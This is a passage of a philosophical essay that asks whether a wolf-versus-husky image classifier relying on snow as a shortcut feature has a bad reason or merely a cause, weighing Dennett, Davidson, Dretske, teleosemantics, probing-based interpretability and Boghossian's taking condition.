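Dennett gives a closer parallel in a footnote. Two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Similarly, if the classifier is trying to identify wolves and believes that snow indicates them, 20 of its 100 answers are mistakes, but if it is sorting by snow, none are. The answers alone therefore do not determine whether the classifier has a bad reason.

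Dennett's own arguments favour the plainer description, though one could stop at saying that no fact is missing. His Martians miss something because the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour is visible only from the intentional stance. With the wolf classifier, "it is sorting by snow" already describes the whole pattern, so adding a belief does not help us predict its outputs. Dennett made the same complaint about treating a lectern as having beliefs.

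A stricter test of real patterns supports the same conclusion. Geometry Matters reports Millhouse's argument that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. The belief predicts nothing until it is combined with an aim and an inference, while sorting by snow needs only one rule. Zerilli himself allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would serve just as well if it were equally brief and accurate.

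### Which tests could break it?

Testing the classifier on more photographs could at least show what it is sensitive to. If it has a belief about snow, that belief should affect its output when snow looks blue at dusk, but not when a white patch is sand. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier answered "wolf" for light backgrounds as well as for snow, so it would probably treat white sand like snow. That would count against both snow descriptions and suggest that it sorts by light patches. A classifier that could tell snow from sand would bring back the tie, since it might just be a better snow detector.

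Evidence for a belief would have to be behaviour that the belief predicts and the sorting rule does not. Dennett describes a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If the trainer moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only a sequence of movements would poke its nose into empty air. Dennett expects his mouse to take a fifth step, because it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce some.

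Dennett complains that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's experimental boxes hide this difference by leaving the animal only one movement that would suit its purpose. The wolf classifier is always in such a box. It receives a photograph and returns one of two labels, so it has no opportunity to take the equivalent of a fifth step.

A more versatile system would have such opportunities. If it believed that snow indicates wolves and could request a close-up of one part of a blurred photograph before answering, it should ask to see the ground. If it learned that someone had hand-picked the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it, it should become less confident about new photographs. It should also expect more wolves in pictures taken in winter, before seeing them. None of this follows from the rule "say 'wolf' if there is snow".

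An example Zerilli discusses shows how much such tests can matter. A system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover than others, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who concluded from the records that asthma protects people would make the same predictions about those patients as a network that had merely learned to lower its risk estimate whenever the word "asthma" appeared. But the doctor would change her mind on learning about the treatment, and would be alarmed if a colleague sent an asthmatic patient home untreated, whereas the network would go on lowering its estimate.

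### Dropping to the design stance

Dennett's early account also suggests a verdict that conflicts with Zerilli's. When an agent does something unexpected, we first revise our view of what it knows or wants, and question its rationality only as a last resort. Dennett argues that this approach can fail with a creature that can reason from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" about some subjects but not others. We would have to stop crediting it with the general rule and give it a separate rule for each subject on which it succeeds. As the exceptions multiply, the intentional stance becomes too cumbersome to use, and we end up predicting the creature from its design.

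The wolf classifier is, from the start, in the state that process ends in. It has one rule for one subject, and nothing suggests that it could take the same step about anything else. On this view, its response to snow is a feature of its design, and a defect if its users want it to identify wolves. The snow explains the output as a non-rational cause, not as a reason.

Zerilli could reply that a false belief need not be irrational. The classifier's training made it reasonable to expect snow with wolves, and all its answers are consistent with that expectation. However, something with only one general belief can easily be consistent. Dennett's strategy is useful for people and animals because they have many beliefs and desires, which mostly fit together in ways we can work out.

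Rigidity alone should not count against the classifier, since people can be rigid too. A farmer might be convinced that snow brings wolves, whatever anyone tells her. But she would also bring her sheep in when snow was forecast, repair her fences before winter, and blame wolves if a lamb went missing while there was snow on the ground. We can predict all of this from her belief, which is much shorter to state than a list of her responses to snow. The more kinds of behavior a shortcut feature affects, and the more those effects fit together, the stronger the case that the system has a bad reason. If the feature affects only one kind of output, always in the same way, the design stance is enough.

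The Waterbirds network is somewhat more complex than the wolf classifier because it responds to both the bird and the background. But we can predict its answers well by adding a score for the bird to a score for the background. Beliefs would explain its behavior better only if it did more than classify pictures.

Zerilli himself suggests that we should generally expect a deeper explanation from a simpler system, because what happens in it may not sufficiently resemble a decision. This reservation bears on his example of the wolf classifier. He describes it as a deep learning model, but the part that Ribeiro and colleagues trained was a logistic regression that used features from a deep network. He considers logistic regression easy to explain, so a description of the mechanism would also have been short and accurate in his "very pure case".

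### Thermostats and apple trees

Many philosophers object that Dennett's theory attributes beliefs, and so reasons, to things that plainly have none. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. He also says that the intentional stance works to some extent for plants, and that people in places with late spring storms should grow apple trees that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". On this view, an apple tree that blossomed in a warm February and lost its flowers to frost drew a false conclusion from the weather. The warmth is much like a shortcut feature, since it usually accompanies spring but does not make it spring. Yet hardly anyone would say that the tree reasoned badly.

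Dennett answers that a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, though enormously. A simple thermostat's states have very little meaning, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Suppose we let it see people shivering, gave it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it choose and buy its own fuel. It would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that its states were about heat and the particular room it heats, but there would be no point at which it suddenly acquired beliefs.

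This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it weakens Zerilli's reading of the wolf classifier. If someone renamed the classifier's two labels "winter" and "summer", it would do a fair job of sorting holiday photographs, with no change to its weights. Snow would then be a good reason for its answers. Only the labels that people attached to the training pictures make its answers about wolves rather than the season. The classifier may have a belief in the slight sense that a thermostat does, but that sense is too weak to support attributing to it the belief that snow indicates wolves.

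### Can prediction show that a reason was a cause?

Davidson's argument about the word "because" raises a different objection. Someone may have a reason that predicts what she does but isn't her reason for doing it. Larry went to the barber because he wanted a haircut, but his wish for a bottle of cream soda would have predicted the trip just as well.

Zerilli recognises the problem. His example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, but he says it would be somewhat misleading because race did not determine them. He also admits that someone could predict an agent's behaviour by simulating it and be no closer to understanding it. He therefore wants explanations to be brief as well as predictive, and thinks that citing beliefs and desires is one good way to achieve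 this. Requiring brevity makes explanations easier to understand but does not rule out false ones.

The four hypothetical wolf classifiers described earlier present the same difficulty. They would all give the same answers to the 100 pictures, so anyone who went by the answers alone would have to credit all four with the same belief and the same reason. But in one of them the wolf's shape is an unused reason, and in another the shape causes the answer through an irrelevant surge.

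Dennett argues that a predictive pattern of the right sort is already a causal power, and that we can test for this power by varying one thing at a time. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the lettering would matter much less than whether passers-by could understand it. An explanation of the crowd should therefore cite the belief that the sign produces.

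This is a good answer when we can vary what something means separately from how it looks. For the wolf classifier, we could compare snow with white sand, and its answers would probably follow the brightness. We can also vary things inside a system, which would distinguish the jolt classifier from the idle-shape one. Dennett can accept all such evidence, but it concerns how the classifiers work, which belongs to the design stance. We cannot determine from the intentional stance alone whether a reason caused an output by the wrong path.

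### Davidson's wider web

Davidson also held that to have beliefs is to be open to interpretation as a rational agent, but he set a much higher standard. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* explains that Davidson's interpreter assigns beliefs and desires to make someone's attitudes as coherent as possible in light of her behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch controls it. Her action makes sense because it fits into a broader system of attitudes. Someone who believes that there is snow in a picture will normally also believe that snow is cold, that it melts, and that it falls in some places and not in others. The wolf classifier has at most a belief about the picture and a belief about wolves, without a broader system of attitudes for them to fit into.

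Davidson held that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, which he thought was impossible without language. He took surprise to be a sign of this understanding, since someone who is surprised recognises that things are not as she believed. Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate the idea with the hammer orchid, which has a lip that resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. Murphy suggests that a man deceived by a plant in the same way could have a mistaken belief, but that the wasp has no belief at all and "just does what it does".

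A classifier that labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow is in much the same position as the wasp. During training, the algorithm measured the classifier's errors and adjusted its weights. Someone might say this shows that the classifier was capable of surprise at that stage, but the adjustment only changed how it would respond in future, and nothing in the classifier registered that an earlier answer had been false.

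Roskies argues that Davidson's standard is too high. Many psychologists think children first understand false beliefs at about four, but two-year-olds plainly have beliefs. If Davidson meant only an awareness that things may not be as they seem, babies appear to have it before they can speak. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other, and looked longer if the screen then came down to reveal only one. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) also reject the view that only people form beliefs rationally.

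These objections make a much stronger case for babies and animals than for the wolf classifier. One can drop the language requirement and still expect a believer to have many connected attitudes. Even Hurley, who is more willing than Davidson was to attribute reasons to animals, expects those reasons to be connected. The classifier's response to snow is not related to anything else it might believe or want. On Davidson's view, it therefore has no reason for its answer, good or bad, so there is no reason from which a deviant causal chain could start.

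Davidson's standard does not exclude the classifier merely for being a machine. *Rational Animals* leaves open whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they come into existence.

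## Does an internal representation of the feature make it a reason?

Anyone who thinks the four hypothetical wolf classifiers give the same answers for different reasons has to say what inside them makes the difference. Representationalists say that a system has a reason only if an internal state with content helps cause what the system does. A state has content if it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, as a belief or a map can. On this view, snow is the wolf classifier's reason only if some state in the classifier represents the snow and helps produce the answer "wolf".

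Most representationalists also require a representation's content to make a difference to what the system does. If a brick from Hoboken breaks a window, where it came from makes no difference, and *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's worry that the contents of our beliefs might be just as irrelevant to what we do. The same worry applies to networks, because a network multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results, and this arithmetic would be the same whether the activity represented snow, wolves or nothing.

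### Fodor's structured symbols

Jerry Fodor developed one answer in "The Language of Thought" (1975) and "Psychosemantics" (1987). On his view, someone who believes that it is raining has a symbol in her head that means it is raining and works the way beliefs do. The symbol has parts, like a sentence, and the brain's machinery responds only to how they are arranged. Even so, a machine that turns any pair of the form "if P then Q" and "P" into "Q" will never go from true premises to a false conclusion. Content matters to thinking because the structure of the symbols follows the structure of what they mean.

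A reason of this sort is hard to find in the wolf classifier. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts contain the same parts. A unit whose activity rises when there is snow has no parts to rearrange, so the classifier cannot combine "snow" with anything else to represent, for example, that the snow is behind the animal and not on its back.

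Fodor's standard is probably too strict as a general test for reasons. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can be true or false although it is not built like a sentence. A mouse that turns left because its map shows food there seems to have a reason for turning left.

### States recruited for what they indicate

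Dretske's own theory, in "Explaining Behavior" (1988), requires no sentence-like structure. It starts with indicators, states that depend reliably on some condition, as the position of a fuel gauge's needle depends on the amount of petrol in the tank. It also relies on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes that Sandis applies to robots. When a cooling room makes a furnace come on, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the thermostat to the furnace. Dretske thinks the content of a belief explains behaviour in the way the electrician's work does, by explaining why an internal state has the effect it has.

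The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates the theory with a rat that can get food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on:

1. Some perceptual state of the rat indicates that the light is on. At first this state has nothing to do with pressing the bar.
2. Training links the state to pressing, so that the rat presses when it is in that state.
3. The link forms because the state indicates the light. A state that came and went regardless of the light would have been no use for timing the presses.
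4. Indicating the light is now the state's function. The state therefore represents the light, and it misrepresents if something else sets it off.

On this theory the state is a belief or, in Stich's words, "at least a proto-belief".

A classifier's training can follow the same steps. Suppose that one unit has activity x = 1 when there is snow and x = 0 when there isn't, and that a weight w determines how much this unit raises the probability of "wolf". Suppose too that all the weights start at zero, so the classifier gives every picture a probability p of 0.5. In logistic regression, the first round of training changes w by

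η · Σ (y − p) · x

where the sum runs over the training pictures, y is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With ten wolves on snow and ten huskies on grass, each wolf contributes 0.5 and the huskies contribute nothing, so the weight rises by 5η. If only five of the wolves were on snow, along with five of the huskies, the contributions would cancel and the weight would stay at zero. The snow unit gains control of the output because snow goes with the label.

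On Dretske's theory, a shortcut is close to a textbook case of a minimal reason. The light in the rat's box is much like a shortcut feature, since its only connection to food is the one an experimenter set up, and nobody would call the rat's pressing deviant because of that. Adversarial noise is usually not a minimal reason, because no internal state gained control of the output by indicating it, although some noise may imitate features whose internal indicators did gain control that way.

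One could object to Dretske's theory that only the classifier's present weights affect its answer to a new picture. A classifier that got the same weights from a random number generator would give the same answers, yet the theory implies that only the trained classifier has a reason for them. This is less strange if the question is why snow leads to "wolf" in each classifier. In the trained one, it does so because snow went with wolves in the training pictures, and the duplicate has no such history to explain the link.

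The theory is permissive. The animal that learned to blink at a tone seems to meet the same conditions, so anyone who is sure that the tone is not the animal's reason for blinking will want a stricter theory.

### Snow or wolf?

A theory of this kind also has to specify what a state represents. When every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow and no husky does, the snow unit carries as much information about wolves as about snow. Information alone therefore can't determine which of them the unit represents, or explain how a representation could be wrong. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation can be false. A rock carries information about the temperature just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing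 it.

If the unit's state means "snow", it is accurate when the image shows a husky in snow. The mistake then comes in the step from snow to "wolf". This makes snow a bad reason for the output, which resembles an inference from the bad premise that snow indicates wolves.

If the state means "wolf", it is false when the image shows a husky in snow, and the label follows from it without further error, which resembles misperception. Someone may mistake a coiled rope for a snake because of a shadow on it, but she does not reason from the shadow and may not have noticed it. Similarly, the snow would help produce the false impression of a wolf. It would be a merely explanatory reason for the output, and the classifier's reason would be the supposed wolf, much as Othello's reason was Desdemona's supposed infidelity.

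Neither interpretation makes the output deviant. If the state means "wolf" and there happens to be a wolf in the snow, the state is true by luck, but it still leads to the label in the ordinary way.

Dretske hoped that learning would fix the content. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that learning does not make misrepresentation possible, and the wolf classifier shows why one might think so. A unit that responded to snow during training would also have responded to white sand, if any of the pictures had shown it. So perhaps it indicated "snow or white sand" all along, in which case it makes no mistake when it responds to a beach. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

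Fodor proposed to explain what a thought is about without appealing to history. On a dark night a horse might make someone think "cow", but only because cows make them think "cow". If cows lost this effect, horses would lose it too, but cows would keep it if horses lost it. Fodor held that the thought is about cows because of this one-way dependence. In the wolf classifier, wolves activate the unit only because there is snow around them. Wolves on grass don't activate it, while snow does even without wolves. The unit's activation would therefore mean "snow". But snow may activate the unit only because it is a light patch, and then the same reasoning suggests that the activation means "light patch".

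### What produces the state and what uses it

Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function, offer two more ways to decide whether an internal state represents snow or wolf. The standard example is a toad, which snaps at small moving things. In the wild these are mostly insects, but in a laboratory a toad will also snap at a strip of cardboard.

Karen Neander thinks the state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The toad's visual system responds to size and movement, not nutritional value, so in her view the toad's state represents something small and moving. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. The state causes the toad to snap and swallow, which helped its ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them. So for Millikan the state represents food, and it is false when the cardboard triggers it.

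Neander's approach suggests that the state in a deep network trained from scratch on wolves and huskies means "snow", since the early layers learned to respond to the look of snow. On Millikan's approach, the state's meaning depends on the condition that made it useful to the layers that turned it into a label. The training algorithm scored those labels against the animals' true species, so the label "wolf" was correct because the animal was a wolf. The state would then mean "wolf", and a husky in snow would make it false.

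Millikan can give this answer even though nothing in the classifier responds to wolves as such. A beaver that splashes its tail to warn of danger is usually mistaken, but on her theory the splash still means danger, because other beavers benefit from diving only when there is danger.

Neander's approach gives a different result for the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built. Its features came from the Inception network, which Google had trained before anyone chose the wolf photographs, so responding to snow as a sign of wolves is not one of their functions. At most they represent bright or textured patches. Only the weights that combine the features were trained on the wolf and husky photographs.

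### Looking outside the classifier

Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that a system's content depends largely on its history and surroundings, and they think it is a mistake to look for that content mainly in the system's computations. They compare that mistake to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable, when its value comes from how people use it.

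In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because someone once gave him that name and later speakers passed it on. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that sorts loan applicants into high and low risk. Training on past cases that people had labelled takes the place of the original naming. On their account, SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because people trained it on that property.

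It may be unclear which property that is. Suppose the programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". If the output means the property shared by all cases with that label, it means "high risk or one of these three people". If it means the property the programmer intended to mark, it means "high risk". In the wolf classifier's case, all the pictures labelled "wolf" show both a wolf and snow, so what they share does not settle whether the output means "wolf" or "snow". If the labeller's intention fixes the meaning, the output means "wolf".

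Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever of these theories gives a system's users the most knowledge. This test could favour either answer. Where wolves and snow nearly always go together, users who take the output to mean "wolf" may learn something about wolves. Elsewhere they would be wrong so often that they would learn more by taking it to mean "snow".

Determining the content of the output would also show which answers are mistakes, which Dennett's approach did not settle. But the content of an output is not the system's reason for it. Cappelen and Dever write, "Without content, there are no reasons", but acknowledge that they have explained how SmartCredit can say that someone is high risk, not why it says so.

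They nevertheless suspect that studying a network's insides will not reveal its reasons, because people have always explained their actions without knowing how their brains are structured. That is true, but people can answer questions and act on their beliefs in many ways, and they can still be wrong about their reasons. The four wolf classifiers cannot answer questions or act on beliefs in many ways. They could also all have had the same training pictures, labels and users, so if snow is a reason in one of them and not in another, the difference must lie inside them.

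### Does the classifier also have to represent the link?

Someone who infers "wolf" from snow relies on a connection between the two. To represent this connection as well as the snow, the classifier would need a state that means "snow indicates wolves". But it may have only a weight that makes the snow unit raise the score for "wolf".

Chalmers gives one reason to count the weight as a belief. He distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its units' activity, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Perhaps the classifier likewise believes that snow indicates wolves, even while it processes a picture of grass.

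But people can use a dormant belief for many purposes, whereas the wolf classifier's snow weight can only change the scores for the labels. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. However, when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An edit to the snow weight would have even more limited effects.

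A representationalist can accept that the link is a mere disposition. Fodor held that a thinker must represent the contents of its thoughts, but that the rules by which it moves between them can be built in. Some links have to be unrepresented anyway, or every inference would need a further premise to license it, which is the regress Lewis Carroll described. In Dretske's example, the rat has no separate state representing that the light means food. On these views, snow can be the classifier's reason if one of its states represents snow and its weights dispose it to answer "wolf" when it is in that state.

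### Testing for content

Researchers can test some of these claims. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. A pattern of activity in a network represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property.

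To test for information, researchers train a probe, which is a separate classifier that tries to predict the property from the network's internal activity. The information that the activity h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. A probe's average error, on the measure that researchers normally use, cannot fall below this remaining uncertainty. So if a probe does well on new examples, the activity must carry a good deal of information about the property.

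To test whether the network uses the information, researchers alter its activity so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Since the network could extract the information in many ways, Harding requires the alteration to make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers less certain.

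Testing for misrepresentation requires altering the model's internal activity so that the probes' outputs become more accurate. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could alter its internal activity so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that would support the explanation.

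When the image shows a husky in snow, this test favours reading the unit's state as "snow" rather than "wolf". If the state means "snow", it is already accurate and needs no correction. To show that it falsely means "wolf", researchers would have to move the unit's activity towards "no wolf" without changing its information about snow. They can't do this in the wolf classifier, because its only information about wolves is its information about snow. Millikan could answer that the state may still mean "wolf" even if this test can't show it.

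Harding's criteria also pose a problem for the idea of a deviant shortcut. In the idle-shape classifier, the shape meets the information criterion but not the use criterion. The same is true of the jolt classifier. Any animal's shape sets off its surge, so a properly controlled intervention, which would remove only the information about which animal it is, would not change the answer.

If representation requires use, neither classifier represents the wolf's shape, so the shape can't be an unused reason in one or start a deviant causal chain in the other. A shortcut can be deviant only if the state it bypasses gets its content from some other use. For example, the Waterbirds network used the bird's appearance to label birds on a grey background, so it could represent the bird even in pictures where the background determined the label.

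Whether use elsewhere counts depends on how we define representation. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, and so less useful in explanations. The paper also drops the requirement of misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a weaker requirement, that the information be available to other parts of the system whether or not they use it. A state that could not influence anything downstream would play no part in producing or explaining behaviour. The idle shape state might pass this test if other parts of the network could draw on it, but would fail if it had no path to them.

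### A log of reasons

Chalmers thinks researchers should identify more than the features a network represents. If the concept "wolf" is active, the network might be representing that there is a wolf or that there isn't one. He calls for "propositional interpretability", which would identify propositions and the system's attitudes to them, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. An ideal tool would keep a running record of these attitudes. It would also record the system's reasons by linking an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later one.

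For the wolf classifier, such a log might record the judgement that there is snow, the judgement that the animal is a wolf, and a link between them. But one attitude can play a substantial role in forming another without being the reason for it. The enraged juror's belief in the evidence played a substantial role in forming her verdict, so the log would wrongly list it among her reasons. To exclude it, the log would also have to record how the belief led to the verdict.

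Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a notion of attitude so broad that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He reports that nobody yet has a broad and reliable method for finding such attitudes, but he describes some partial successes. In one, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to find the activity that corresponded to a black tile on a particular square. When they changed it to the activity for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is better evidence that the activity represented the tile than a change in output alone would be, because the new moves fit what the altered activity seemed to represent.

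Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a method that they describe as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each neuron, or unit, as a reason that speaks for or against various propositions. They first run a network on a set of examples and list the neuron's activity on each one. To measure how strongly the neuron supports a proposition A, they start with a probability distribution b over the examples, usually one that treats them all as equally likely. They then multiply each example's probability by e raised to the neuron's activity on it, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a new distribution b′. The strength is

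½ · log [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) / (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

or half the logarithm of the factor by which the neuron changes the odds of A.

Applying the formula to a snow unit quantifies the problem of content. Suppose the unit's activity is 1 when there is snow and −1 when there isn't, and that half the pictures show wolves and half show snow.

| Pictures | Strength for "there is snow" | Strength for "it is a wolf" |
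|---|---|---|
| All the wolves and none of the huskies are on snow | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the wolves and 20% of the huskies are on snow | 1 | 0.49 |
| Half the wolves and half the huskies are on snow | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the method cannot distinguish the two propositions, because Hornischer and Leitgeb identify a proposition with the set of examples in which it is true, and here the pictures with snow are exactly the pictures with wolves. The unit works the same way in all three rows, so how strongly it supports "wolf" depends on which pictures the researcher chooses.

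Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity counted most strongly against it and reversed their activity. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Making the network give a particular digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits.

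They also found neurons associated with positive or negative sentiment in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, as it classified sentences from film reviews. By altering ten neurons at a time, they changed correct "positive" answers to "negative" in 97.9% of cases, and correct "negative" answers to "positive" in 98.6%. However, they pushed some of the neurons to several times their ordinary activity in the opposite direction, which may take the network well outside its natural range of states.

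In another experiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a digit-recognition network to give its output neurons stronger reasons for the right digits. Under adversarial noise, it was more accurate than a network with ordinary training, scoring 78.6% against 69.9% at one noise level and 44.6% against 27.1% at a higher one. They tried only one method of attack and did not compare the training with established defences.

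The strength of a neuron is better evidence that its activity supports a classification than that the network has a reason for it. Strength depends only on how the neuron's activity varies across the examples, so one could calculate it for a single pixel of a photograph, or for a neuron with no connection to the output. The interventions add evidence that the network uses the neurons. But even a successful intervention doesn't show whether a neuron that supports "wolf" represents a wolf or only responds to the snow.

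### Is a detector a representation?

William Ramsey argues in "Representation Reconsidered" (2007) that merely detecting something is not representing it. He thinks we should call a state a representation only if it does something that makes the description useful, and that reliably responding to one condition and triggering another is not enough. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. The snow unit seems to be a similar link between the snow and the label. If Ramsey is right, the classifier has no representation of snow and so, for a representationalist, its output is a case of non-rational causation.

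Dretske could reply that the snow unit controls the output because of what it indicates. But a gunsmith also puts the firing pin where it is because it responds reliably to the trigger. Ramsey thinks this explains why the pin is a good link but doesn't make it a representation. Appealing to error does not help much either. If a worn pin slipped and fired the gun when nobody had touched the trigger, we would say that it had malfunctioned, not that it had misrepresented the trigger.

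Neuroscientists commonly say that some cells in the visual system represent edges, and Chalmers uses these cells as a standard example of how a state can get its content from the information it carries. If Ramsey is right that detectors do not represent, much of this talk is mistaken, as he accepts. One could instead hold that representation comes in degrees and that detectors represent only slightly. This would fit the idea of a proto-belief, and it would let snow be the classifier's reason in an equally weak sense.

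A better reply is available for systems that use a detector's state in several ways. Suppose the snow unit helped a network to label the animal, estimate the season and decide whether to examine the ground more closely. These effects would have little in common except that they were all appropriate when snow was present, so saying that the unit represents snow would help to explain them. In the wolf classifier, the unit only helps to label the animal, and we can describe it as a step in a causal chain without explaining any less.

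Ramsey does accept that maps and models represent, because a system can use them as stand-ins for the things they describe. The Othello network is a plausible example, since its internal states seem to track the whole board and the network uses them to select its moves. A network with a similar model of a photographed scene might represent both the animal and the snow behind it, but still label the photo based on the snow. Its representation of the snow would pass Ramsey's test, which the wolf classifier's snow unit fails.

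## Must the model take the feature to support its output?

Even if a network represents the snow in a photograph and this representation leads it to answer "wolf", the representation might only cause the answer, as one thought can cause another without being a reason for it. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a habitually depressed man who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then routinely thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

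According to Boghossian, the man is not inferring because he does not take his enjoyment to support the claim that there is suffering. The taking condition requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. Boghossian adapts it from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgement because we are aware of other truths that justify it. Frege's wording would rule out bad reasoning, so Boghossian requires only that the reasoner take the premises to be true and to support the conclusion. Snow could therefore be the wolf classifier's reason, provided the classifier took it, even mistakenly, to support "wolf".

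Simpler ways of separating the depressed man from a reasoner face objections. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts a transition as reasoning if representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, replies that the depressed man's thoughts meet this condition, since his thought of having fun brings on the thought of suffering. Shea also thinks that inference needs more than a transition that depends on content. The difference also can't be that a reasoner's premises support the conclusion, because then bad reasoning would not be reasoning.

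Boghossian acknowledges that the taking condition leaves the problem of deviant causal chains in place, because the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way. The enraged juror may well have taken the evidence to show that the accused was guilty, and that thought may be what enraged her. If the condition is correct, a classifier reasons from snow only if it takes snow to support "wolf". If it does take snow that way, it is reasoning from a bad reason, unless the taking leads to the answer by an irregular path like the juror's rage.

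### What the condition explains

Boghossian argues for the condition mainly by appealing to responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that occur to them. He thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something people do, and that taking the premises to support the conclusion makes it their own doing. Nobody blames the wolf classifier in this way, although people may blame whoever built it.

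The condition also explains why remarks like "There is snow, so it's a wolf, but snow is no evidence that it's a wolf" sound absurd. If inferring were just one judgement causing another, the last clause would not conflict with the inference. On Boghossian's view, the speaker takes the snow to support the conclusion and then denies that it does. The wolf classifier cannot have this conflict because it has no way to deny that snow is evidence.

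A mathematician should be troubled to learn that her premises make her conclusion probable but do not prove it, while a scientist need not be. Boghossian explains this difference by how each of them takes the premises to bear on the conclusion. The wolf classifier is not like the scientist merely because it returns a probability. That number is how likely the animal is to be a wolf. It does not describe how the snow bears on that conclusion, and the classifier would return the same kind of number even if nothing in it linked snow to wolves as evidence to conclusion.

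Boghossian also observes that some inferences seem impossible to make. Ordinary people could not infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because they cannot see that the axioms support it. An engineer could still build a machine that goes straight from the axioms to the theorem. Boghossian concludes that hard-wired transitions can be anything, since they need no approval. The wolf classifier is a less extreme case, because its training tied its answers to evidence of a sort. But the training algorithm compared the answers with the labels, and the classifier has only the resulting weights.

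### Carroll's regress

The simplest reading of the condition is that the reasoner has a further belief about how premises and conclusion are related. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why such a belief cannot be one more premise. Suppose that someone accepts the first two of these claims and wants to draw the third:

1. There is snow in the picture.
2. If there is snow in the picture, the animal is a wolf.
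3. The animal is a wolf.

If she also needs the premise "if 1 and 2 are true, then 3 is true", she will then need a fourth premise, which says that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion. Each added premise requires another, so she never reaches the conclusion about the wolf.

The extra belief might instead be a background belief that helps her draw the conclusion without being a premise. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the reasoner bases her conclusion on it, and Boghossian points out that basing is what we wanted to explain. Another difficulty is that children reason before they have sophisticated beliefs about reasoning. A boy playing hide-and-seek may have no concept of a premise, but when he sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, he can reason that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind the hedge.

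Because of the regress, finding one more representation in a network would not settle whether the model takes the feature to support its output. Suppose researchers found a state in a larger classifier that meant "snow indicates wolves". The classifier would still have to get from that state and its representation of snow to "wolf", and the same doubt would arise about whether the two states were its reasons for that output or merely caused it.

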